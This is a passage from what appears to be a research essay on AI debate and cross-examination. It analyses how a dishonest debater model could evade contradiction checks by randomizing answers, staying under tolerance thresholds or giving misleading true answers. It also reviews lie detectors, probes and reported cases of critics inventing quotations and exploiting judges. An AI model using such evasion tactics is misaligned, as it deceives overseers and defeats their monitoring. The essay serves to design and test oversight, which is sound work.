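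Neither role improved reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates were all close to 50%, and the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Before training, the smallest model sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn from training, and they don't think small scale alone explains it. But their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and they list model size, shallow debates and noisy judging as limitations. Their results show that stating useful probabilities was too hard for these models, but we can infer little from them about much stronger ones.

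*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that doesn't need the estimator's probabilities. A states whether each subclaim is true or false. B can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge it.

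In the drug example, if A claims that two-thirds of the studies are favorable when most are not, at least a quarter of the studies it calls favorable must be misreported. B therefore has at least a 25% chance of picking a misreported study, even if it can't recognize one. Over three such levels, the chance of catching A is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to questioning people, without access to how they reach their answers, can do fundamentally better on these arguments.

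However, this protocol assumes that an honest A answers every subclaim correctly, so it leaves little room for random errors. If 5% of an honest A's final answers were wrong by chance, it would complete 190 repetitions without a loss only about once in 17,000 tries. Counting losses wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a liar that made no other mistakes might lose only 1 debate in 64, or 1.6%, while the honest but noisy debater lost 5%.

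*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead has a single AI prove its answer to the judge. One of its methods requires that the result stay the same if a few human answers change, since people make mistakes anyway. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

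## Whether a dishonest debater gains by randomizing

With a shared coin, the debater doesn't control the random draw, but in ordinary cross-examination each copy of the debater samples its own answer. A dishonest debater could therefore vary its answers on purpose and pass off the contradictions as sampling noise. Whether this helps the debater depends mainly on how many contradictions the judge excuses.

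### When the judge forgives nothing

Consider a judge who rules against any debater whose copies contradict each other. A debater that randomizes is in effect choosing by lot among fixed plans, each of which gives one answer to every possible question. If it picks plan *r* with probability $P(r)$, and that plan beats a given opponent before a given judge with probability $W(r)$, its overall chance of winning is

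$$\sum_r P(r)\,W(r)\le\max_r W(r)$$

When a debater picks at random among fixed plans, its expected score is an average of the plans' expected scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one fixed plan does at least as well as randomizing. *Unbounded entanglement in nonlocal games* (2014) and *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* use this argument for games in which two partners agree on a strategy and then answer separate questions without communicating, much as copies of a debater do.

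For example, suppose a liar wins 30% of its debates if all its copies say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, and 20% if they all say that it means the ice and the air. If the copies all follow one coin toss to choose between these answers, the liar wins 25% of the time. If two copies toss separate coins, they contradict each other half the time and lose those debates, so the liar wins only 12.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20).

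Randomizing can still help against an opponent that has to guess. If the honest debater had to choose which step to attack before hearing what "the iceberg" meant, a dishonest debater that had picked between the two meanings at random, with equal odds, would escape half the time. Cross-examination removes this advantage because the honest debater can ask which meaning is intended before choosing a step.

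Barnes and colleagues argue that the honest debater can also handle answers that vary. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so the honest one should be able to predict how often the dishonest debater's copies will give each answer. It can attack whichever step fails under their most common answer. If the dishonest debater then switches to another meaning, the honest one can keep asking until a copy gives the common answer, then quote it. With two possible answers, the more common one comes up at least half the time, so the chance of missing it in ten questions is at most about one in a thousand.

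A reader of the writeup doubted that copies would know everything about each other, because two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each learn little about the other's. One reply suggested using a single model for both debaters, so that they shared its internal activity as well as its weights.

The honest side can also learn how often the liar gives each answer by questioning copies of the liar. If the copies say "only the ice" 60% of the time, most of a group of nine will give that answer only 73% of the time. But the nine answers will include both meanings 99% of the time, which is enough for this judge to rule against the liar. If the copies say "only the ice" 95% of the time, most of the nine are almost certain to say it.

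### Copies that toss the same coin

A liar's copies can avoid contradicting each other by following the same random choice. They could get it from a shared seed, or the liar could pick a meaning at random and write it in its private notes before the judge freezes the debater, so that every copy restored from that moment has the same note. But the liar then has one fixed meaning for the whole debate, and the honest side can discover it with a question.

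Coordination is more valuable when the opponent must act first. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "forgetful penalty shoot-out". A soccer player chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before the kick. The player scores only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way.

If both players choose at random, the shooter's two choices match half the time and the goalkeeper guesses wrong half the time, so the shooter scores 25% of the time. Always shooting left against this goalkeeper would score 50% of the time. But then the goalkeeper would always jump left, the shooter would switch to right, and so on. The game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone. But if one coin toss decides both of the shooter's choices, they always match,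 the shooter scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does, and an equilibrium exists.

Barnes and colleagues worry that cross-examination may have no equilibrium and may lead to strange or unstable behavior in training, because it rewards a debater for being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time, but if they settle on rock, the other team can work this out and play paper. The teams have no secret way to coordinate, so neither can settle on a strategy.

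They raise this as a concern but don't prove it for debate. The comparison also fits a liar better than an honest debater, which loses nothing if its opponent knows what it means. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy, the liar may keep changing strategies without gaining an advantage. Training might still be unstable if the honest side is slow to adapt.

There is also no known quick way to check whether a particular debate game is stable. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether such games have an equilibrium is computationally hard, even with only two players who have opposite interests, one of whom has perfect memory. The difficulty remains when players coordinate. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) cites Koller and Megiddo's proof that computing an equilibrium in games with forgetful players is NP-hard, which means no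 known method can do it quickly in every case.

### What a tolerance gives away

A judge who rejects every debater that contradicts itself will also reject some honest ones. At a noise rate of 5%, an honest debater asked ten questions will contradict itself at least once about 40% of the time, so the judge has to tolerate some contradictions. But a liar can then change its answers as often as the judge tolerates. If an honest debater's copies conflict with its recorded answer 10% of the time, a liar that would otherwise always answer consistently can give a more convenient answer 10% of the time and have the same rate of disagreement.

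Moving 5 percentage points of probability from one answer to another on a single question can raise a dishonest debater's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. However, if the debater needs a convenient answer on only one of 20 questions and makes the same shift on each, it will get at least one 64% of the time.

The judge can detect a liar that exceeds the honest rate, but may need many answers. Let $p_0$ be the honest rate of disagreement and $p_1$ the liar's. To catch the liar 80% of the time while failing an honest debater 5% of the time, the judge needs about

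$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

answers from separate copies. The table gives the results for an honest rate of 10%. The last column applies if the judge doesn't know the honest rate and has to estimate it from an equal number of honest answers.

| Liar's rate of disagreement | Answers needed if the honest rate is known | Answers needed from each side if it is not |
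|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 160 |
| 15% | 250 | 540 |
| 12.5% | 950 | 2,000 |
| 11% | 5,700 | 11,600 |

If the gap between the liar's disagreement rate and an honest debater's is halved, the judge needs roughly four times as many answers to tell them apart. The ten questions suggested in the 2020 rules are far too few. To fail no more than 5% of honest debaters, the judge would have to allow up to three disagreements in ten answers, and a liar whose copies disagree 30% of the time would then pass 65% of the time.

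The judge could pool answers from 25 debates to get 250, but the pooled rate doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Suppose 100 questions include 10 that decide a debate. A liar could answer the other 90 consistently and contradict itself on those 10, giving it a disagreement rate of exactly 10%. Noise in an honest debater's answers is unrelated to which questions matter. If 10 disagreements fell at random among the 100 questions, five or more would land on the decisive ones about once in 1,500 tries. So the judge should mark the decisive questions in advance and check them separately.

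If the judge tolerates some contradictions, a dishonest debater may also gain by having each copy randomize its answer independently. Under a fixed plan, copies that get the same question in the same context all give the same answer, because nothing distinguishes them. This is no disadvantage if the judge punishes every contradiction, but a tolerant judge may be more lenient when the copies disagree. For example, the judge might excuse a debater that switches to "the ice and the air" if one or two of its ten copies gave that answer too, because the model seems unsteady on this question. A liar with a fixed answer never gets this excuse, but one whose copies each independently say "the ice and the air" 20% of the time gets it 57% of the time.

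Tewolde and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about an absentminded driver. The driver passes three identical exits, cannot remember how many have gone by, and earns 6 points only by taking the third. Always exiting and always continuing both earn nothing, as does choosing between them with a single coin toss at the start. Continuing with a probability of two-thirds at each exit earns about 0.89 points on average. To deny a liar a similar advantage, the judge should base the tolerance for inconsistency on how much honest answers vary, not on how much the debater's own copies appear to vary.

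### A loose threshold and more samples

Collecting more answers doesn't help the judge catch a liar whose rate of disagreement is below the allowed limit. If the limit is 15% and the liar's copies disagree 12.5% of the time, the liar passes 82% of the time with 100 answers and 99% of the time with 1,000.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, found this problem when checking the output of AI systems that run on other people's computers. The operator records an answer that nobody can change later. A challenger then runs the same model on the same question several times, and a program scores how different each new answer is from the recorded one. The challenger accepts the recorded answer if the median score is below a threshold.

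A fixed threshold of 0.608 worked well on easy cases. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when the operator made up a confident, wrong answer to the right question, 26 of 29 fabrications passed with one rerun and 27 passed with five. Honest reruns typically differed by only 0.088, so the threshold was about seven times looser than a typical question required. One fabrication reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles and still scored only 0.115, because the program mostly measured whether two texts shared a topic.

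Alimoğlu then tried setting a separate threshold for each recorded answer. The challenger ran the question five times, measured the differences between those five answers, and set the threshold at the mean difference plus one standard deviation. The operator had to record an answer before these reruns. The table compares this rule with two fixed thresholds on the same data.

| Threshold | Honest answers accepted | Fabrications caught | Fabrications aimed at the new rule caught |
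|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.608 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 29 | 0 of 15 |
| Fixed at 0.437, chosen after seeing the results | 15 of 15 | 9 of 29 | 2 of 15 |
| Set from five later reruns | 15 of 15 | 19 of 29 | 11 of 15 |

In the last column, the attacker knew the rule and ran the model itself to estimate the threshold. Its estimates showed no clear bias but were often wrong for individual answers. Secrecy explains only part of the result, because in 8 of the 11 cases where the rule caught this attacker, knowing the exact threshold would not have kept its answer from being caught. Most of the improvement came from a tighter threshold on questions that the model answered steadily. Against an attacker that could skip unpromising questions, the rule succeeded only 6 times in 10. With three reruns instead of five, the rule also rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Alimoğlu evaluated the rule on stored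 data and has not deployed it.

In debate, too, a judge should decide for each question how much disagreement to allow, and a debater should commit to its answer before it can learn that limit. However, Alimoğlu's challenger compares a possible lie with honest reruns, whereas frozen copies of a lying debater may repeat the lie, so the answer would match its reruns. The liar could also make its copies disagree, which would loosen a threshold based on their spread. The comparison answers therefore have to come from an honest baseline. The judge should also test for contradictions directly, because a general similarity score can stay high even when a fact is reversed.

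### Forecasters who pass tests without knowing anything

Randomizing can be much more powerful when a judge tests stated probabilities against events. In the usual mathematical setting, a forecaster announces a theory that gives the probability of every future outcome, and a tester checks it against what happens. The tester wants a forecaster who knows the true probabilities to pass almost every time. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reviews proofs that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass many such tests by choosing a theory at random.

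Foster and Vohra proved this in 1998 for tests of calibration. In 2003, Sandroni extended the result to a broad class of tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) explains that the result holds even when the tester has limited data. The result requires that the forecaster know the test in advance and that the tester be willing to accept any true process.

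Randomizing helps the forecaster because an opponent can defeat any fixed rule. An opponent who knows the next forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. If the forecast is random, the opponent doesn't know which outcome to choose. One of Olszewski and Sandroni's proofs treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew which probabilities nature was using, announcing them would pass the test with, say, 95% probability. Under certain conditions, the minimax theorem then implies that a single random method of choosing theories passes with almost the same probability against every possible sequence of outcomes.

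Some tests avoid this result. Olszewski and Sandroni construct one that also examines what a theory would have predicted if events had gone differently. Any random method of choosing theories will fail this test on some sequences of outcomes, but they don't claim that those sequences are likely, or that the test would probably catch an ignorant forecaster. Other valid tests rely on further assumptions. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* allows only processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, assumes that the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, show that payment contracts can often separate informed from ignorant experts when tests can't.

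Comparing two forecasters is closer to debate. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired accuracy within a fixed time, provided their forecasts differ enough. Suppose the chance of rain each day is either 90% or 10%, with equal frequency. An ignorant forecaster can say 50% every day and be perfectly calibrated, while an informed rival gives the true probability for each day. If the outcome the rival considers more likely happens on nine of ten days, the results are about 40 times more probable under the rival's forecasts than under the ignorant forecaster's (1.8⁹ × 0.2).

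Suppose nature randomly sets each day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. With only one expert, this is indistinguishable from a steady 50% chance, so an ignorant forecaster who always says 50% describes the process correctly. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that the forecaster loses this defence when a rival knows each day's true probability. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses a different test, which checks whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. The ignorant forecaster fails this test because it rains on 90% of the days when the rival says 90%, not on 50% of them. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. False experts fail for all but a "small" set of true processes, where "small" is a technical term that does not mean improbable.

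These results give some support to judging two debaters against each other, because debate also assumes that at least one side is honest. But the theorems assume that the tester can observe a long series of outcomes and that one expert knows the exact probabilities. A judge in debate usually can't observe the truth, and an honest debater can be mistaken. Feinberg and Stewart show that when no expert has this knowledge, a similar test can stop several false experts from all manipulating it at once, but it must also fail some true ones.

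Unlike an ignorant forecaster, a dishonest debater may know the truth and lie on only one important question. A long record of accurate forecasts wouldn't reveal that lie. The theorems also don't show that a liar can pass cross-examination by randomizing, because cross-examination checks whether copies contradict each other, while the theorems are about whether forecasts match events. They apply more directly when supervisors score a debater's stated probabilities on questions whose answers later become known.

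### How well models can randomize

To imitate an honest debater's sampling noise, a dishonest debater has to give a convenient answer at roughly the right rate, and current models do this badly without help. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A debater that behaved this way and tried to give a false meaning 10% of the time would never give it. Letting the open models reason made their choices less random.

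An opponent that learns from predictable choices can exploit them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. An attacker facing a truly random inspector would succeed 75% of the time. Against the models, an attacker that targeted the least inspected server would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

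Models can fail to follow a distribution even when they can describe it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), GPT-4o was asked to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, but stated the percentages correctly when asked to describe the distribution. In the one model family tracked across training stages, the problem got worse with each stage of instruction training. Raising the temperature helps little, because the gap between the top two scores was sometimes so large that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

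Giving models a source of randomness largely solves the problem. When Foster let them request random numbers, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, which is about what chance alone would produce. The models had more trouble knowing when to randomize. In a game where a predictable player loses money, some often didn't use the random numbers, and an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against four of the six models.

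A model can also produce usable randomness in its own text. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) told models to write a random string first and then calculate their choice from it. Each character may be somewhat predictable, but combining many of them makes the result much less predictable. Across five models, this reduced the gap between the requested and actual distributions for a biased coin by 85% to 98%. The judge therefore can't rule out deliberate randomizing by withholding a random number tool. But if the judge can read the copies' reasoning, a random string that decides what "the iceberg" meant would be plain evidence that the debater had not settled on a meaning.

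Random choices within a single conversation may also be too regular. Foster had models choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row, while they could see their earlier choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas chance would produce about 12 such sequences. Separate frozen copies can't balance their answers this way because they don't see each other's answers.

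All these experiments measured how well models randomize when told to, so they are only weak evidence about a debater that has learned, by training against a tolerant judge, to vary its answers.

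## Choosing the penalty and what it teaches the debaters

After estimating how likely it is that a contradiction came from a lie, the judge has to choose a penalty. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debater caught lying loses the debate, but a judge could impose a milder penalty instead. The choice affects whether the judge reaches the right answer in a given debate and, during training, how the debaters learn to argue.

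### What each verdict risks

The mildest penalty holds the debater to its copies' most common answer for the rest of the debate. A liar can then no longer switch answers, and an honest debater loses little unless its copies split almost evenly. A stricter judge could strike out the disputed claim and everything that depends on it, which may leave an honest debater without a step its argument needs. If the judge ends the debate by ruling against the accused debater, and that debater was honest, the wrong answer wins.

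Missing a lie does less harm, because the honest side can still win on the arguments. Suppose practice debates with known answers give the following chances that the judge reaches the wrong answer.

| Verdict | If the accused debater is honest | If it is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the contradiction | 10% | 40% |
| Hold the debater to its most common answer | 12% | 25% |
| Strike out the claim | 30% | 15% |
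| End the debate and rule against the debater | 100% | 0% |

Write *h* for a figure in the middle column and *l* for a figure in the last. A stricter verdict does more harm if the debater is honest and less if it is lying, so it is worth imposing when

$$\frac{P(\text{lying})}{P(\text{honest})}>\frac{h_{\text{strict}}-h_{\text{mild}}}{l_{\text{mild}}-l_{\text{strict}}}$$

Ignoring the contradiction is best when the probability that the debater is lying is below 12% (odds of 2 to 15). Holding the debater to its usual answer is best from 12% to 64% (18 to 10), striking out the claim is best from 64% to 82% (70 to 15), and ending the debate is best above that.

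The same two quotations can therefore call for different verdicts, depending on how the questioner obtained them. In the earlier examples, a contradiction between the only two answers sampled made lying 86% likely, which is enough to end the debate. If the questioner picked the pair from ten answers, the probability was 71%, and the judge should only strike out the claim. If the questioner found the contradiction by testing ten different points, the probability was 57%, and the judge should hold the debater to its usual answer.

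When the probability of lying is 71%, the judge could also ask for two more answers before deciding. If they conflict, the probability rises to 94%, and the judge should end the debate. If they agree, it falls to 52%, and the mildest penalty is best. Asking for the two answers leaves the judge with the wrong answer 13% of the time, compared with 19% if they strike out the claim immediately. The extra questions are worth asking unless the judge considers them more than about 6% as bad as a wrong verdict. Once the judge is more than 91% sure that the debater is lying, another pair is pointless, because even two matching answers would leave the probability above 82%. If the judge can ask more questions, they could compare the debater's answers with and without a stake.

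These thresholds apply when both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad. Suppose instead that the debate is about whether a plan is safe, and that accepting an unsafe plan is ten times worse than rejecting a safe one. The threshold for ruling against the debater that calls the plan safe then falls from 82% to 32%, while the threshold for ruling against the debater that calls it unsafe rises to 98%.

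### Random errors slow training down

A wrong verdict in one debate can't be undone, but over many training debates random errors partly cancel out. Suppose noise reverses a share *e* of verdicts and is equally likely to hurt either side. A strategy that would otherwise win a share *W* of its debates now wins

$$(1-e)W+e(1-W)=e+(1-2e)W$$

If noise reverses a fraction $e$ of verdicts, the better strategy still wins more often, but its advantage is multiplied by $1-2e$. Training then needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many debates to detect the same advantage. That is about 1.6 times as many when $e$ is 10% and 6.25 times as many when it is 30%, while at 50% the debaters learn nothing from the verdicts.

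In their debate training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reduced this noise by asking the judge for eight independent votes on each debate. A debater that won six of them received a reward of 0.75, and its opponent received 0.25. Averaging eight votes cuts the variance from the judge's sampling to an eighth, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

One of their side experiments suggests that an unreliable judge can slow learning considerably. The critic, the model that argues against each solution, quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for doing so. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, and they suggest that the judge may have been too noisy and stubborn.

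### Penalties that fall on honest uncertainty

More training does not help if the errors fall mainly on honest debaters that are unsure. Suppose a debater would win 60% of its debates without a certain true claim and 70% with it, but loses automatically if two copies of it contradict each other about the claim. If the copies disagree with probability *d*, the claim is worth making only if $0.7(1-d)>0.6$, so *d* must be below about 14%, which corresponds to a noise rate of about 8%. At a noise rate of 30%, making the claim would cut the debater's win rate to 41%.

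The debater would therefore learn to leave out difficult claims, or to state them too vaguely for copies to contradict each other. It could also learn false confidence, because copies that all assert the more likely answer without qualification never disagree. Letting the copies state probabilities removes the incentive to be overconfident.

Penalizing every change of answer would also discourage corrections. An honest debater that finds a mistake in its arithmetic would have to choose between repeating the mistake and losing. The rules could exempt corrections that a debater announces before anyone questions it on the point.

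A liar can avoid the penalty by memorizing its story, as the retrained GPT-3 did when it learned to confirm all its lies. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) argues more generally against training on behavior alone. Deception succeeds only if nobody recognizes it, so training on a behavioral test may reward models for passing the test rather than for being honest.

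### Giving credit for fewer lies

If only perfect honesty wins, a debater may gain nothing by telling fewer lies. Barnes and colleagues worried that training would have no gradient toward honest play (no signal that small steps toward honesty improve the reward) if the judge preferred complete honesty to dishonesty but didn't reliably prefer less dishonesty to more.

Suppose a debater makes ten claims and the questioner draws two answers about each. As before, honest copies contradict each other 9.5% of the time and lying copies 60% of the time.

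| False claims out of ten | Chance of at least one contradiction | Average number of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 93% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 63% | 1.0 |

If a single contradiction loses the debate, cutting the number of lies from ten to five raises the debater's chance of avoiding that loss by only about 0.6 percentage points. If each contradiction instead strikes out only the claim it concerns, each lie the debater drops saves about half a claim on average. Striking out claims therefore gives a steady training signal, although an honest debater still loses about one claim in ten.

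A reader of the 2020 writeup suggested that competition between two dishonest debaters might also provide a gradient, because the one that lies more often will usually be caught first. Suppose the judge catches every lie and the first debater to be caught alone loses. If one debater lies in 10% of its statements and the other in 20%, the second loses 69% of the time. The reader added that the effect depends on how much judges reward debaters for correcting irrelevant details.

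*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on how to reward debaters, proposes scoring each statement separately. A debater gets 1 point for a convincing refutation, loses 2 points if the opponent then refutes its own argument, and gets nothing for conceding. Suppose the debate ends with probability *p* after a dishonest refutation, and the opponent otherwise exposes it. The liar's expected score is

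$$1-2(1-p)=2p-1$$

The expected score from lying is negative if *p* is below one half, so conceding is better. If a debater lost only 1 point for being refuted, the expected score would be *p*, and lying in the hope of having the last word would always be better than conceding.

The 2-point penalty also means that a debater gains on average by lying whenever the opponent exposes the lie less than half the time. The essay acknowledges that if convincing false refutations always exist, honesty may not be the only stable outcome. Its author later added a note conceding that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game. But under this scoring a debater loses little by withdrawing a doubtful claim, which is useful when its copies disagree.

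### What researchers have trained so far

The main experiments in training debaters have not used cross-examination of copies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a clear gain in judge accuracy from such training. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions.

In the mathematics debates of Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the models chose their own answers, and in some versions the model that wrote the solution could reply to the critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7% after debate training, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate helped more when the judge was weakened, and adding the reply helped further.

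A cross-examiner might learn tactics like the critic's. The critic sometimes nitpicked ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution, so in cross-examination the system that runs the copies should supply the quotations.

Instructing the critic to be honest did not stop this behavior. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. In a summary, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a lying critic is acceptable in their design because they keep only the first model's solutions after training. In such a design, a cross-examination penalty should be judged by whether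 it improves those solutions, even if the critic remains dishonest.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton matched debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training and saw no clear cycling between strategies. However, their game did not include cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues feared would cause such cycling.

They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved but the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, the critic gained by saving its best attack for the final turn. The post suggests borrowing two rules from American competitive debating: cross-examination after each opening speech, and a ban on new arguments in the closing speeches. It reports no experiments. A speaker under this kind of cross-examination remembers all its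 earlier answers, so its answers aren't independent of each other the way answers from frozen copies are.

A penalty also works only if the judge responds to the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied 200 debates in which each debater had three turns and was assigned a true or false statement. The study involved no training. It found that human judges corrected their judgments and weaker AI models did not. Before using an AI judge to train debaters, developers should therefore check that it changes its verdict when shown a contradiction.

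### Training models to be consistent

Developers could instead reduce honest noise by training models to give the same answer to equivalent questions. This has worked outside debate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot has followed an instruction. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced errors but required running the model several times. Training a small Qwen model to vary less across paraphrases made it more consistent and more accurate, with no extra computation when it was used.

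An explicit penalty for inconsistency may be unnecessary. For models that control robots, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found no clear gain from such a penalty over training on varied instructions. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewarded small Qwen models for consistency in their judgments and critiques of other models' answers. This method used no human labels and got better results than the other training methods in the paper. None of these experiments used cross-examination or tested whether the models lied.

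Consistency training could make contradictions less useful as evidence. Suppose it cuts the honest noise rate from 5% to 1%, so that two honest copies disagree 2% of the time instead of 9.5%. If it also cuts a liar's rate of disagreement from 60% to 6%, the likelihood ratio for a contradiction falls from 6.3 to 3. Developers should measure both disagreement rates again after training.

### Detectors that read reasoning and internal activity

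When a contradiction leaves the judge undecided, a lie detector can provide further evidence. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. One is a language model that reads the debater's written reasoning. Another is Pacchiardi and colleagues' test, which asks unrelated questions and uses log probabilities. The other two are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on conversations that included a follow-up question about whether the model had lied.

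When prompts led 31 open-weight models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But most did much worse on the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a belief. On prompted lies by the original versions of these models, the log-probability detector and the probes had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest.

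The table shows how much each detector's result on the trained liars would help a judge who already thinks lying is 71% likely. It assumes that each detector is as accurate on lies as on honest answers, and that its errors are unrelated to the contradiction.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained liars | Likelihood ratio if it reports a lie | New probability of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.50 | 1.0 | 71% |
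| Existing probe | 0.52 | 1.1 | 73% |
| New probe | 0.65 | 1.9 | 82% |
| Reader of written reasoning | 0.82 | 4.6 | 92% |

Only the detector that reads the reasoning would clearly justify ending the debate, but its score probably overstates how well it works, because Cooney and colleagues chose models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their reasoning. They also did not train models to evade the detectors. If developers used a detector's output as a training reward, the debaters might learn to evade it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other evidence.

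*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship program to train better lie detectors. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to classify whether their own statements were lies. On kinds of lies included in the training, the AUC (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds of lies it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without this training.

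A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no special training. Models were also better at spotting lies when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" than when it was about themselves. A judge could therefore show the transcript to a separate strong model instead of asking the debater. One of the settings, a simulated debate under interrogation, produced many lies, but its prompts explicitly told the models to lie. Those lies would be trivial to detect for a monitor that could see the instructions.

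Random variation also affected the labels. At first, Hopkins and colleagues counted a model as sycophantic if a hint about the user's opinion moved its answer toward that opinion. But hints sometimes changed answers at random in both directions, so many of the supposed lies were probably noise. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with more information, about 25% of all labels changed. A detector trained on the original labels could learn to mistake random changes for lies, which is the error a judge wants it to prevent.

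### Misleading answers that are true

Some deception contains neither a contradiction nor a falsehood. Berger gives the example of Bronston, a witness asked in an American court hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. The answer was true, but it wrongly suggested that he had never had a personal account.

Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading but true one. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma 2 chose the misleading truth 74 times, Llama 3.1 67 times and Mistral 22 times. Choosing from a list is easier than inventing a misleading answer, so these figures don't show how often a debater would mislead with true statements on its own.

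Probes trained to recognize false statements often missed true but misleading ones. They flagged 84% of the lies for both Llama and Gemma, but only 54% of the misleading truths for Llama and 47% for Gemma. Training the probes on short dialogues raised detection of misleading truths to 74% for Llama and 64% for Gemma. It also reduced false alarms on honest answers, from 23% to 7% for Llama and from 18% to 5% for Gemma.

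A contradiction penalty might encourage true but misleading answers, since every copy can repeat them without contradicting the others. Holland and colleagues point out that even a debater arguing honestly for the correct verdict can choose which true claims to present, and in what order. The questioner can at least prevent an evasion like Bronston's by asking whether the witness personally ever had an account. Each copy must then admit to the account, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that another copy might contradict.
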